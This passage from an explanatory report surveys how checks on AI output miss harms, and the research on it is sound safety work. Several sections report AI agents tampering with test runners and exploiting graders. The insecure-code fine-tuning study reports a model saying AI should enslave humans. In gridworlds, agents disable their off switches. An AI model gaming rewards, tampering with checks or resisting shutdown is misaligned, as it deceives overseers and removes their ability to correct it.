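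High total scores hid failures. GPT-Image-2 had the highest average for single-image edits, at 4.08. Of its 644 results that scored at least 4, 48.9% failed badly on at least one checklist item, as did 31.3% of those that scored at least 4.5. The checklist covers missed changes as well as unwanted ones, so these figures are not rates of collateral damage. GPT-Image-2 averaged 4.05 for preservation, close to the best of the 15 systems, which suggests that OpenAI has largely fixed the weakness of version 1.5.

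### A retinal scan that turns into another patient's

In medicine, a change too small for most viewers to notice can make an edited picture worthless. *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (Posada, Karbole and colleagues, 2026) examines edited scans of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors could use such edits to visualise how a patient's disease might progress or respond to treatment. The edit should change the signs of disease and nothing else about that patient's eye.

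The scans came from optical coherence tomography, which shows the retina in cross-section. In these scans, one person's eye differs from another's in subtle ways, such as layer thickness and the position of blood vessels. The disease, age-related macular degeneration, affects several layers at once, so an editor can't simply protect everything outside a small region.

The researchers had 43,165 scans of 6,157 eyes, some of them spanning up to seven years. For many eyes, they could therefore compare an edited scan with a real later one. They tested three methods:

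- SDEdit adds random noise to the original scan and then removes it while following a description of the new state. The more noise it adds, the stronger the edit.
- Prompt-to-Prompt first works out how the generator could have produced the original scan. It then repeats the process with the new description, but for some of the steps it reuses the original links between words and parts of the image.
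- InstructPix2Pix receives extra training on pairs of real scans that show the same eye at different times.

To test whether an edited scan still showed the same eye, Posada and colleagues trained a separate program as a referee. Given two scans, it decides whether they come from the same eye, and they set it so strictly that it accepted at most 0.1% of pairs from different eyes. Because the referee sometimes fails to recognise an eye even in two real scans, they counted only the eyes whose real later scan it accepted:

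agreement = edited scans accepted / real later scans accepted

For example, if the referee accepts the real later scans of 90 eyes and the edited scans of 63 of those eyes, the agreement is 70%. A second referee predicted the patient's sex, which editing the disease shouldn't change. It was much less accurate than the first, with an F1-score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.71 versus 0.97.

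The researchers then chose the settings for each method twice. They first considered only how realistic the edited scans looked and how well they showed the requested stage of the disease, then also considered whether the eye was still the same. For SDEdit and Prompt-to-Prompt, the second choice was a weaker edit, which preserved the patient's identity better and reduced realism and success at showing the requested stage only slightly. For InstructPix2Pix, the two choices hardly differed.

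When the researchers chose the settings without considering identity, SDEdit lost the most of it. Four clinically trained readers confirmed this without knowing which method had produced a scan. Each reader saw 240 pairs of scans, 60 for each of the three methods and 60 with only real scans, and judged whether both scans showed the same eye, as they did in half of the pairs. The readers judged SDEdit's edits to show a different eye more often than the same one. With the other two methods, they did about as well as with real scans.

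Someone who developed SDEdit by the usual criteria would therefore have chosen a setting that often produces a convincing scan of somebody else's eye. A patient shown that scan as a forecast would have no way of noticing that the eye was not theirs. The description given to the editor covers only the findings in the eye, so questions derived from it would not test whether the eye is the patient's.

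The measure of editing success was weak, because the program that recognised disease stage had an F1-score of only 0.57 and only 26% of the test cases involved a change of stage. This makes it less certain that the weaker edits reduced editing success so little. The loss of identity is better supported, because the referee and the readers found it independently.

### How far to trust the judges

Most of these scores depend on a vision-language model, which can overlook errors even when told what to look for. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. They generated a good picture for each of 750 prompts and made altered versions with one clear error each, such as a misspelt shop sign or a shadow pointing towards the light. People checked that each error deserved a lower score, and four leading models then judged the pictures.

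When the models scored one picture at a time, between 32% and 56% of the errors left the score unchanged, depending on the model and the instructions. When they compared the good and faulty pictures side by side, they failed to prefer the good one in 18% to 36% of cases. Violations of physics and common sense were the hardest to detect. Instructions that named the qualities to judge reduced missed errors, so a checklist of specific questions may also work better than an overall score.

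However, side-by-side comparison can also penalize harmless changes. The benchmark includes changes that should make no difference, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, which missed the fewest errors in direct comparison, preferred the original to the altered version in about 86% of these cases. A judge this sensitive would raise many false alarms if someone used it to look for unwanted changes.

Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, examined what else influences judges of edited pictures. They took 1,196 edits and added 13 cues that should not affect the rating, such as a coloured frame, a caption or an invented claim that most other judges had liked the result. That claim raised the ratings given by all five judges. When the judges compared two edits, swapping the order reversed up to 60.9% of a judge's decisions, whereas repeating the same question reversed between 1.0% and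 10.5%.

One of the cues was a small sticker on the edited picture. It changed GPT-5.5's rating for preserving details by almost two points out of ten on average, about twice the change when the model rated the same picture again. Huang and colleagues count this as a bias because the requested edit is as good as before. But a preservation score should reflect unrequested changes like this sticker, so a judge that lowers its rating is arguably right. The invented opinion and the order of the pictures are better evidence of bias, since neither changes the picture.

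Agreement with people can also be weaker evidence that an automatic rater works than it seems. Agrawal and colleagues built a rater that matched the human verdict on overall success 74.7% of the time. On average, about 17% of the edits in their human evaluation succeeded overall. If the 74.7% refers to these pass-or-fail verdicts, a program that rejected every edit would have matched them about 83% of the time.

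The safest way to use such judges is probably to show them two pictures in both orders and accept a preference only if it stays the same. Khan and colleagues ran their comparisons in both orders for this reason. For edits, one of the two pictures can be the original. A new picture has no original, and comparing it with another generator's attempt reveals only differences between the two. If both generators draw every doctor as a man, comparing their pictures will not reveal this.

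## What a model learns when only conformance is rewarded

AI developers also use conformance checks to train models, so a harm that a check misses can affect what a model does in later tasks.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt receives a score called the reward. Training then makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. For code, the reward is often 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. For medical advice or an essay, a second model may grade each attempt against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A simpler method, rejection sampling, keeps only the best attempts and trains the model to imitate them.

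Suppose a model writes the customer export eight times. Six versions pass the three tests, and two of those six save the file in a public folder. All six receive a reward of 1, so using the public folder doesn't lower the reward. The developer could subtract a penalty for side effects, but would first need a way to measure them.

### Keeping the best of 16

Whether such training makes a harm more common depends on how the harm is related to the score. Let s be an attempt's score and h its harm, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. If both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and have a correlation of ρ, then

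h = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) × e

where e is the part of the harm that is unrelated to the score. Keeping the best of 16 attempts raises the average of s by about 1.77 and doesn't change the average of e. The average harm therefore rises by 1.77ρ.

| Correlation between score and harm | Change in average harm | Attempts with harm at least 2 standard deviations above the old average |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.53 | 0.4% (2.3% before selection) |
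| 0 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 0.3 | +0.53 | 6.4% |

If the choice of folder doesn't affect whether the tests pass, selection leaves use of the public folder as common as before. Selection makes a harmful shortcut more common when the shortcut also raises the score. If scores and harms follow a bell curve, even a modest correlation of 0.3 between them almost triples the share of very harmful attempts. Real scores and harms may not follow that curve, and the correlation can change when a model discovers a new shortcut. Goel and colleagues found that models which solved more DeepSWE tasks also left more unneeded code. This fits a positive correlation but doesn't show that training caused it.

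*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen team, has data on real shortcuts. The team examined an agent's behaviour on coding tasks, 59.99% of which it passed. With a pass-or-fail reward, a behaviour's share of passing attempts is its share of all attempts, multiplied by its own pass rate and divided by the overall pass rate. The last column applies this formula to three behaviours.

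| Behaviour | Share of all attempts | Pass rate | Share of passing attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a ready-made solution | 4.32% | 72.34% | 5.2% |
| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.03% | 61.69% | 7.2% |
| Tampering with the program that runs the tests | 8.25% | 41.47% | 5.7% |

Selection would make retrieval more common and tampering less common, with small changes in each round adding up over the many rounds of training. If the pass rates stayed the same and each new model behaved like the attempts kept from the previous one, retrieval would reach about 24% after ten rounds.

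### Four ways to reward a coding agent

The Qwen team judges a reward by three qualities. It is scalable if developers can produce it cheaply in large quantities, faithful if it reflects what the user really wants, and robust if it stays accurate while a model learns to maximise it. Most methods have only two of these qualities. Tests are scalable and fairly robust but cover little of what users want. Language models can judge more of what users want, but a model in training can learn to exploit their mistakes. Human experts' judgments are faithful and robust, but there are too few experts to provide them at scale.

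The team tried four sources of reward, and each missed something.

| Task | Source of the reward | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing problems in existing code | Tests | How the agent found its solution |
| Building web pages | A model that grades code and screenshots | Anything that appears only when someone uses the page |
| Everyday work for software engineers | The engineers' replies | Most successes, since users rarely comment on them |
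| Writing whole programs | An AI agent that inspects the program | Bugs that appear only when the program runs, since the agent often just read the code |

To discourage shortcuts in the coding tasks, the team added a monitor that reads the log of each attempt and lowers the reward for shortcuts such as searching for the official fix. On three versions of SWE-bench, the share of attempts that passed using a detected shortcut was 28.57% without this training and 0.56% with it. The share that passed without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The overall pass rate, which is the sum of the two, fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so someone who saw only the test results would have chosen the model trained without the monitor. However, the same monitor was also used to measure the shortcuts, so any it failed to detect were counted as clean passes.

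Models learned to write longer and longer code for web pages because the grader scored longer code higher. After the team replaced this grader with one that clicks through the page in a browser, code length stayed stable.

The engineers' replies were a more faithful signal, but 76.6% of them contained no clear verdict, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive. Users also can't object to harms they don't notice. The employee who asked for the customer export would probably move on to her next request, because she doesn't know the folder is public.

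The inspecting agent sometimes repaired a program before grading it. With more detailed instructions, it picked the best of up to four programs in 67.4% of cases, up from 57.9%. With still more rules, the share fell to 59.6%. The team concludes that developers have to keep updating the reward, because no fixed reward stays effective as models improve.

### Rubrics that reward worse answers

A rubric can cover much more than a test, but listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing everything that could be wrong with it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined 12,956 rubric criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% rewarded correctness or the absence of something undesirable.

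They trained a small model on medical questions with such rubrics. Three leading models then compared its answers with those of the untrained model. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without a rubric. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

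Better grading doesn't solve this problem. When a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, graded medical answers during training, the share of newly credited criteria that all three leading models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. But the training run in which the judges disagreed so sharply also used GPT-OSS-120B.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a similar experiment with a larger decline. Training raised a small model's score on detailed medical rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria, written by doctors and not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These criteria concern whether an answer gets the main decision right and states it clearly. The trained model replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the doctors' criteria for the case.

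The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Mentioning one more relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending a needless, risky test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9. Neither change was larger than the change from a simple paraphrase. No criterion forbade the needless test, so recommending it did not lower the reward.

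Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that such declines come from missing criteria, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes them to the way the criteria are added up. Suppose a rubric for the baby has four equally weighted criteria, and an answer covers fluids, clothing and thermometers but omits the urgent visit to a doctor. The answer earns 75% if the criteria are added up, but nothing if all four must be met together. Grouping the original criteria in this way, without rewording them, raised the score on the doctors' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. A version that rewrote the groups and gave each a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care, reached 36.8. Adding up the criteria clearly causes some of the decline, but even the best version scored far below the untrained model's 54.1.

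In creative and other writing tasks, though, the same kind of training raised the score on separate criteria by 16.0 points. Training the medical model instead to imitate ready-made answers from the same rubric collection raised its score to 66.3. These experiments used small models, and AI judges applied the doctors' criteria.

*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found that some parts of a rubric score fell while the total rose. *AdvancedIF* (2025), which Mahmoud and colleagues cite, studied training on instructions with checkable criteria and found that models fooled the grader by adding long evaluations of their own work. At one stage of training in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight answers to a question received full marks in 41.2% of cases, so the rubric could no longer distinguish better answers from worse ones in those cases.

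*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out random criteria at each step of training, so that a model can't specialise in a fixed list. This may make shortcuts earn less reward, but it can't add criteria that nobody wrote. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead describes a way to repair faulty rubrics before training begins.

### Training on code with hidden vulnerabilities

A model can also learn something much broader than the task it trains on. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment they first published in February 2025. They took the finished GPT-4o model and trained it further, or fine-tuned it, on 6,000 coding tasks. In each example, a user asked for ordinary code and received code with a security vulnerability and no warning. One function copied a file as requested, but also let every user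 of the computer change the copy. It would pass a test of whether the file was copied.

The researchers then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another AI model rated 20% of its answers as misaligned, meaning harmful or malicious, and none of the original GPT-4o's. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans. After the same kind of training, the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

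Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same vulnerable code, but with requests that explicitly asked for vulnerabilities, for purposes such as teaching. These models didn't show similar misalignment, and neither did models trained on secure code. The researchers therefore suspect that the apparent intention matters, because someone who secretly puts a vulnerability into a customer's program is probably malicious, unlike someone who supplies one for a security class.

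The code is the same in both datasets, so in both it would pass functional tests and fail security tests. The vulnerabilities that caused the misalignment were the ones nobody asked for, and finding them requires comparing the code with the request. A developer who filters training data by keeping every example that passes functional tests could therefore keep the examples that cause misalignment.

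A few accidental vulnerabilities probably wouldn't have this effect. Betley and colleagues cite a follow-up study in which misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure. By comparison, about 8% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's working solutions were insecure. In the same study, further training on a small number of harmless examples greatly reduced the misalignment.

However, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that both remedies can hide the problem. Models trained on diluted data, or given harmless training afterwards, could pass ordinary evaluations and still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the original training data. A developer who tests a model only with general questions might therefore conclude too early that the remedy worked.

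Emergent misalignment can also start with shortcuts like those the Qwen team observed. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites studies that found it after models had learned to exploit their rewards, both in artificial tasks and in the reinforcement learning of production models. It also cites a possible explanation, that models learn broad misalignment more easily than misbehavior in only one narrow area.

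The evidence has limits. Most of the training data in these studies came at least partly from other models, and weaker models hardly showed the effect. Answers were also more misaligned when their format resembled that of the training data. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

### Traits that pass through correct answers

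Suppose a developer removes every vulnerable program and every wrong answer from the training data. A model may still pick up bad traits from what remains, as Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They call this subliminal learning. One experiment worked as follows:

1. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the vulnerable code, which made it misaligned. This model was the "teacher".
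2. The teacher solved school mathematics problems and wrote out its reasoning.
3. They discarded every solution with a wrong answer and every one that an AI judge found even slightly suspicious, 56% in all.
4. They trained an ordinary copy of GPT-4.1, the "student", on the rest.

About 8% of the student's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and some recommended murder. The share was below 1% for students whose teachers had trained on secure code or on openly requested vulnerabilities. In another experiment, the teacher produced only lists of numbers. The researchers removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, but almost 10% of the student's answers were still misaligned. Harmless preferences spread too. After training on numbers from a teacher that had been told to love owls, a smaller model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up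 from 12%.

Cloud and colleagues prove that a student which starts with the same parameters as its teacher tends to move in the teacher's direction, whatever the training data are about. For a student that minimises squared error, the reason is short. Let d be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in parameters into the resulting change in outputs on the student's training data. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd, and the student's first step is proportional to JᵀJd. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

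d · JᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0

The overlap is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs in the training data. But the result applies to a small step and doesn't show how strong the trait will become.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, an efficient training method that adds small matrices to a model instead of changing all its parameters. In their experiments with open models, preferences for animals spread only when the matrices were a suitable size, and the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same introductory instructions as the training, but in only 12.9% when it used none. The rate before training was 8.9%.

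*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) contradicts part of this, reporting that the effect doesn't require LoRA. It also reports that teacher and student needn't start with the same parameters, although most attempts to pass traits between different models have failed. Cloud and colleagues saw reliable transfer between different models only with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly have the same starting point. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of animal preferences between a Qwen model and an OLMo model.

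Skills can spread this way too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model got better at counting letters by learning from another Qwen model's answers to unrelated questions. Its accuracy rose from about 27% to as much as 59.8%, while a model from a different family learned nothing from such answers. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* that training a model on number lists can change which animals appear in pictures when an image generator uses that model to read its prompts.

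A stricter conformance filter wouldn't solve this problem, because the mathematics solutions were already correct and a judge had approved them. Cloud and colleagues recommend also tracking which model produced the data. Using data from an unrelated model would probably reduce the risk, but developers often use rejection sampling, in which a model trains on its own successful answers or those of an earlier version. If that earlier version was misaligned, its correct answers could pass the misalignment on.

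## Comparing the state before and after the work

Comparing the state before the work with the state afterwards is the most direct way to measure side effects, whether to penalise them in training or to catch them before accepting an agent's work. The comparison can reveal changes that nobody thought to forbid.

### The customer export again

For the customer export, the company could proceed as follows:

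1. Make an isolated copy of the server.
2. Record its state, including every file, the files' access rights, every database entry and the installed packages.
3. Let the AI system write and run the export function in the copy.
4. Record the state again.
5. Subtract the changes that the task allows.
6. Have someone examine the rest.

The copy protects the real server from damage. It also keeps other people's changes out of the comparison, since customers register and colleagues save files on the real server while the system is working.

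Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, define such a comparison for databases in which every record has a unique identifier. A record counts as added if its identifier exists only afterwards, as deleted if it exists only before, and as modified if it exists both times with different content. If Δ is the set of all these changes and P the set of permitted ones, someone has to examine

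Δ \ P

Suppose the company permits a new function in the code and one new CSV file in a private folder called "exports", and ignores new lines in the server's log.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| New export function in the code | permitted |
| New lines in the log | ignored |
| New CSV file in the public folder | examine |
| New software package | examine |
| Exports from earlier months deleted | examine |

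The comparison reveals the package and the deletion, even though nobody foresaw them. It reveals the CSV file in the public folder only because the company specified the right folder. If the rule had allowed one new CSV file anywhere, the comparison would have missed it. The comparison doesn't reveal the customer's name that a spreadsheet runs as a formula, because the name is inside a file the company asked for.

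### How agent benchmarks compare states

In *τ-bench* (2024), an agent works in customer service for a shop or an airline, talks to a simulated customer and changes a database. It passes only if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome and its messages contain all the necessary information. An agent that gave another customer an unrequested refund would fail, even though no condition mentions that customer. Pysklo and colleagues write that τ-bench doesn't check for changes to unrelated data, but this contradicts the benchmark's definition.

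Comparing the final database with a single correct one is a weak test when the right response is to change nothing, because an agent that does nothing at all passes. *Veritas* (2026) found 24 such airline tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench.

AppWorld, also from 2024, simulates nine everyday applications, including Gmail, Amazon and the payment service Venmo. According to *ProST* (2025), its databases hold 370,000 rows about roughly 100 fictional people, and its 750 tasks come with handwritten conditions for the final state. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that AppWorld also checks for unexpected modifications. An agent asked to pay back one friend should fail this check if it also pays another.

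Agent-Diff applies the comparison to copies of Slack, Google Calendar, the file service Box and the project planner Linear. Every change has to match a condition of the task or concern a field that the benchmark ignores, such as the time of the last update. Any other change reduces the task's score to zero. Of nine models, DeepSeek-v3.2 did best, passing 76% of the runs in which it received no documentation, and Llama 4 Scout did worst with 29%. A run could fail because of unfinished work or side effects, so these rates don't show how common side effects were.

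Some benchmarks forbid only particular changes. Zapier's *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) covers 47 simulated business applications, and in April 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 9.9% of its tasks. The benchmark includes conditions against shortcuts such as emailing everyone in the company to be sure of reaching the right person. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) shows that a list of conditions can miss unrequested changes. Its developers constructed a run with an extra one-dollar transfer. The automatic checks accepted the run because the task had no condition for the accounts involved, but a human auditor rejected it.

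### When several results are correct

Suppose someone asks an agent to book a meeting room for Tuesday, and three rooms are free. Comparing the result with one reference database would mark two of the three correct bookings as wrong.

The simplest solution is to avoid tasks with more than one correct outcome. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), each of τ-bench's 165 tasks is worded so that only one outcome is correct. *E-Bench* (2026) has a model change a database, records the differences and then writes a request that matches them. It keeps the task only if at least two of three other models produce consistent changes from the request. But users won't word their requests so carefully.

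Agent-Diff instead describes the permitted changes by their properties and number. For the meeting room, it could require exactly one new calendar entry, on Tuesday, in any of the three rooms. *MultiVerse* (2026) uses a language model to decide whether the agent's changes are acceptable, given a reference set of changes and a rubric. This is more flexible, but the verdict depends on the model's judgement. *BizAgentBench* (2026) tested its checks on runs that reached a correct result by an unusual route and on runs that deliberately broke a rule.

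People also disagree about what a request permits. *Task Success Is Not Enough* presents SABENCH, a benchmark of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a list of authorised changes. In one task, the agent had to answer a client's complaint, and four of the eleven models tested also commented on the internal ticket about the same problem. SABENCH counts this as unauthorised, though some employers would welcome it.

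Three people who didn't know the benchmark's verdicts judged 106 possible changes. They reached no clear majority on 28 of the changes. Their majority verdict matched the benchmark's on 72 of the remaining 78, and the benchmark was stricter on the other six. The share of all runs that contained an unauthorised change also depends on the rule used. It was 15.2% under the standard rule, 13.3% if agents could make any change to an object they already had permission to edit, and 7.6% if only changes visible outside the company counted.

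### Completed tasks with unwanted changes

Models from early 2026 or before completed 89.2% of the SABENCH runs, and 12.8% of these successful runs included an unauthorised change. The 12.8% is misleading because it includes deliberately ambiguous requests, such as one to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when two emails match. The agent should ask which one the user means, so these tasks have no goal to reach and every run counts as successful. Without these tasks, 60 of 1,477 successful runs (4.1%) included an unauthorised change.

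The rates are much higher in *VeriHarm-Bench*, which Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) built to provoke side effects. They started with 200 tasks for shell scripts, short programs that control a computer. A language model made small, innocent-looking changes to each request until an agent both passed the original test and did some harm. Chen and colleagues kept the 150 best of the resulting 1,046 tasks. Each has a second test that checks the final state for the harm that task provokes.

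One request was to append one file to another and renumber the lines. A sentence added to the request said that running the script again must not append the same content twice. An agent achieved this by emptying the source file after copying it, which nobody had asked for.

| Model | Passed the task's test | Passed and caused the harm | Passed without the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
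| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest pass rate and also caused harm most often. Chen and colleagues kept only tasks in which an earlier agent had already done harm, so these rates don't describe ordinary work. People who checked 25 of the tasks also judged four invalid. But each test looks for only one harm, so the true number of unwanted changes may be higher. All four models tested now have successors.

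### The starting state or a world without the agent

So far, the baseline has been the state before the work began. An overseer can instead compare the result with what would have happened if the system had done nothing.

Suppose a program on the company's server runs every midnight and deletes the data of customers who have asked for this. One night, the export locks the customer database at midnight, so the program can't delete anything until the next day. Comparing the database with its starting state misses the problem, because these customers' records haven't changed. Comparing it with what it would contain if the export had never run reveals the problem, because the records would have been deleted. If the program works normally, the starting-state comparison makes the opposite error and shows deleted records that look like damage by the AI system, while the other comparison correctly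 shows no difference.

The company could get the second baseline by making two copies of the server and letting the AI system work in only one of them. This doubles the number of copies, and chance events may still differ between the two.

The choice of baseline matters even more when it determines an agent's reward, because the agent will then act on it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind showed this in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), using gridworlds, which are simulated boards on which an agent moves from square to square. In one, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it. The agent only has to reach a certain square. When the researchers penalised changes from the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because letting the person eat it would have been an irreversible change. When they instead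 compared the state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, it left the sushi alone.

Doing nothing can be a bad baseline too. In another gridworld, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent receives a reward for taking it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would be broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and earns a penalty at every step. The agent therefore rescued the vase, collected the reward and put it back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

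A third baseline, stepwise inaction, prevents this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, given everything the agent has already done. The rescue then counts as a change only once, and afterwards the intact vase is part of the baseline.

But if the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step, and by the time it breaks, doing nothing would not have saved it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what would happen later with and without the action. They point out that this doesn't work if the agent is driving a car on a winding road. Doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so the penalty doesn't discourage the agent from spilling coffee in the car.

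### Relative reachability

Once there is a baseline, the penalty also needs a measure of how far the actual state has moved away from it. If r is the reward for the task, s the actual state, s′ the baseline state and d the measure, the agent receives

r − β × d(s; s′)

where β determines how much side effects matter. A simple measure asks whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. It reaches its maximum with the first irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one.

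Relative reachability instead measures how many possible states the agent has put out of reach:

d(s; s′) = average over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

In the simplest version, R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it can't.

Take a board with two rows of three squares. The agent starts at the top left and has to reach the top right. A vase stands between them, and the agent breaks it by stepping on its square. There are 11 possible states. The vase is either intact, with the agent on one of the other five squares, or broken, with the agent on any of the six. At the start, the agent can reach all 11. After breaking the vase, it can reach only the six in which the vase is broken, so

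d = 5/11

Walking around the vase leaves all 11 states within reach, so d = 0. Suppose the goal is worth 10 points, each step costs 1 point and β is 11. With the stepwise baseline, the agent pays for the vase once:

through the vase: 10 − 2 − 11 × 5/11 = 3
around the vase: 10 − 4 = 6

Without the penalty, the direct route would earn 8 points and the agent would break the vase. With the penalty, it takes the detour, although nobody told it that vases matter. If β is below 4.4, however, breaking the vase is still worthwhile. If β is very high, the agent may refuse even necessary changes, such as breaking eggs for an omelette.

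### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies several auxiliary rewards. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most that the agent could earn from auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s. The penalty compares this with doing nothing:

penalty = sum over all i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

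scale = sum over all i of Qᵢ(s, nothing)

adjusted reward = r − λ × penalty / scale

Suppose that if the agent did nothing now, it could earn 10 from one auxiliary reward and 6 from another. After breaking a vase, it could still earn 10 from the first but only 2 from the second. The penalty is |10 − 10| + |2 − 6| = 4, and the scale is 10 + 6 = 16. With λ = 0.67, the value Turner and colleagues used, breaking the vase lowers the agent's reward by 0.67 × 4/16 ≈ 0.17. Reaching the goal in their gridworlds typically earned 1.

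The auxiliary rewards don't have to be about vases. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to prevent the side effect in one gridworld. Their explanation is that major damage interferes with many possible goals, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue random goals probably also protects its ability to pursue the ones people care about.

The formula penalises gains as well as losses. Disabling its off switch lets an agent pursue every goal for longer, so a penalty for losses alone wouldn't discourage it.

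Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five gridworlds, and their full method behaved well in all of them. Relative reachability failed in two. In one it put a rescued vase back on the belt, and in the other it disabled the off switch. However, the version tested used the older inaction baseline and penalized only losses, and Turner and colleagues expect that it would have passed with their choices. The baseline may therefore matter more than the choice between the two measures. The full method had a perfect model of its world. A version that learned without one disabled the off switch, because it compared the action with only one step of inaction and missed most of the delayed effect.

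### From gridworlds to larger environments

Relative reachability compares every pair of states, so a world with a million states requires a trillion comparisons. A real server has far more than a million states.

SafeLife tests whether agents can avoid side effects in larger worlds. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow, move and die by simple rules. The agent has to build or remove certain patterns without damaging the others. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) concluded that both penalties needed more research before anyone could apply them to large worlds that change on their own.

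Turner and two colleagues took this up in 2020, and their work became a chapter of his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). With just one randomly generated auxiliary reward, the agent completed its task and avoided many side effects with modest overhead. This is encouraging, but the test environment, SafeLife, is a simulated board with clear rules. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on the same penalty for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check.

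To penalise a language model for unwanted changes while it works on a company's server, a developer would have to estimate what else the model could still achieve after each command. The 2026 benchmarks avoid this by checking for such changes only after the work is done, using tests or lists written for each task.

### What the comparison misses

The comparison won't show whether the package in the customer export sent the customer list to a stranger, because reading the list doesn't change it. A log of network traffic could reveal the transfer, but an isolated copy may have no internet connection, and a package might behave differently there. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, examines the agents' actions and the final state of the project. It only simulates outside services, so it can't fully measure what happens beyond the project.

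Comparing the state before and after the work also misses anything an agent changes and then restores. For example, VeriHarm-Bench would not detect it if an agent made a private folder public for ten minutes to test a download, then made it private again. BizAgentBench also checks the steps in between, so an agent that lets a financial reserve fall below its minimum fails even if it refills the reserve later. The ToolSandbox benchmark checks intermediate milestones and forbidden events, according to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026). Comparing the two states can miss requested work too. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) counted nine tasks out of 206 in which the agent has to write data but the final state is the same as at the start.

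Other effects appear only after the comparison. A package may contain code that does nothing until next month, and deleted exports may matter only when an auditor asks for them.

Comparing the state before and after the work can turn up so many harmless changes that a reviewer misses a harmful one. Suppose an AI system installs a package that adds 4,000 files, the server writes 1,000 log entries, and the AI system makes one private file public. A reviewer who looks at 100 of these 5,001 changes at random has a 2% chance of seeing that the private file is now public. She can exclude the log and the package's folder, but then she won't notice if the AI system deletes log entries or puts customer data in that folder. She can also run a second copy of the environment in which the AI system does nothing, and ignore changes that occur in both copies, since the AI system probably didn't cause them.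 This would remove the routine log entries but not the 4,000 files, which appear only where the AI system installs the package.

### Permissions, undo and approval

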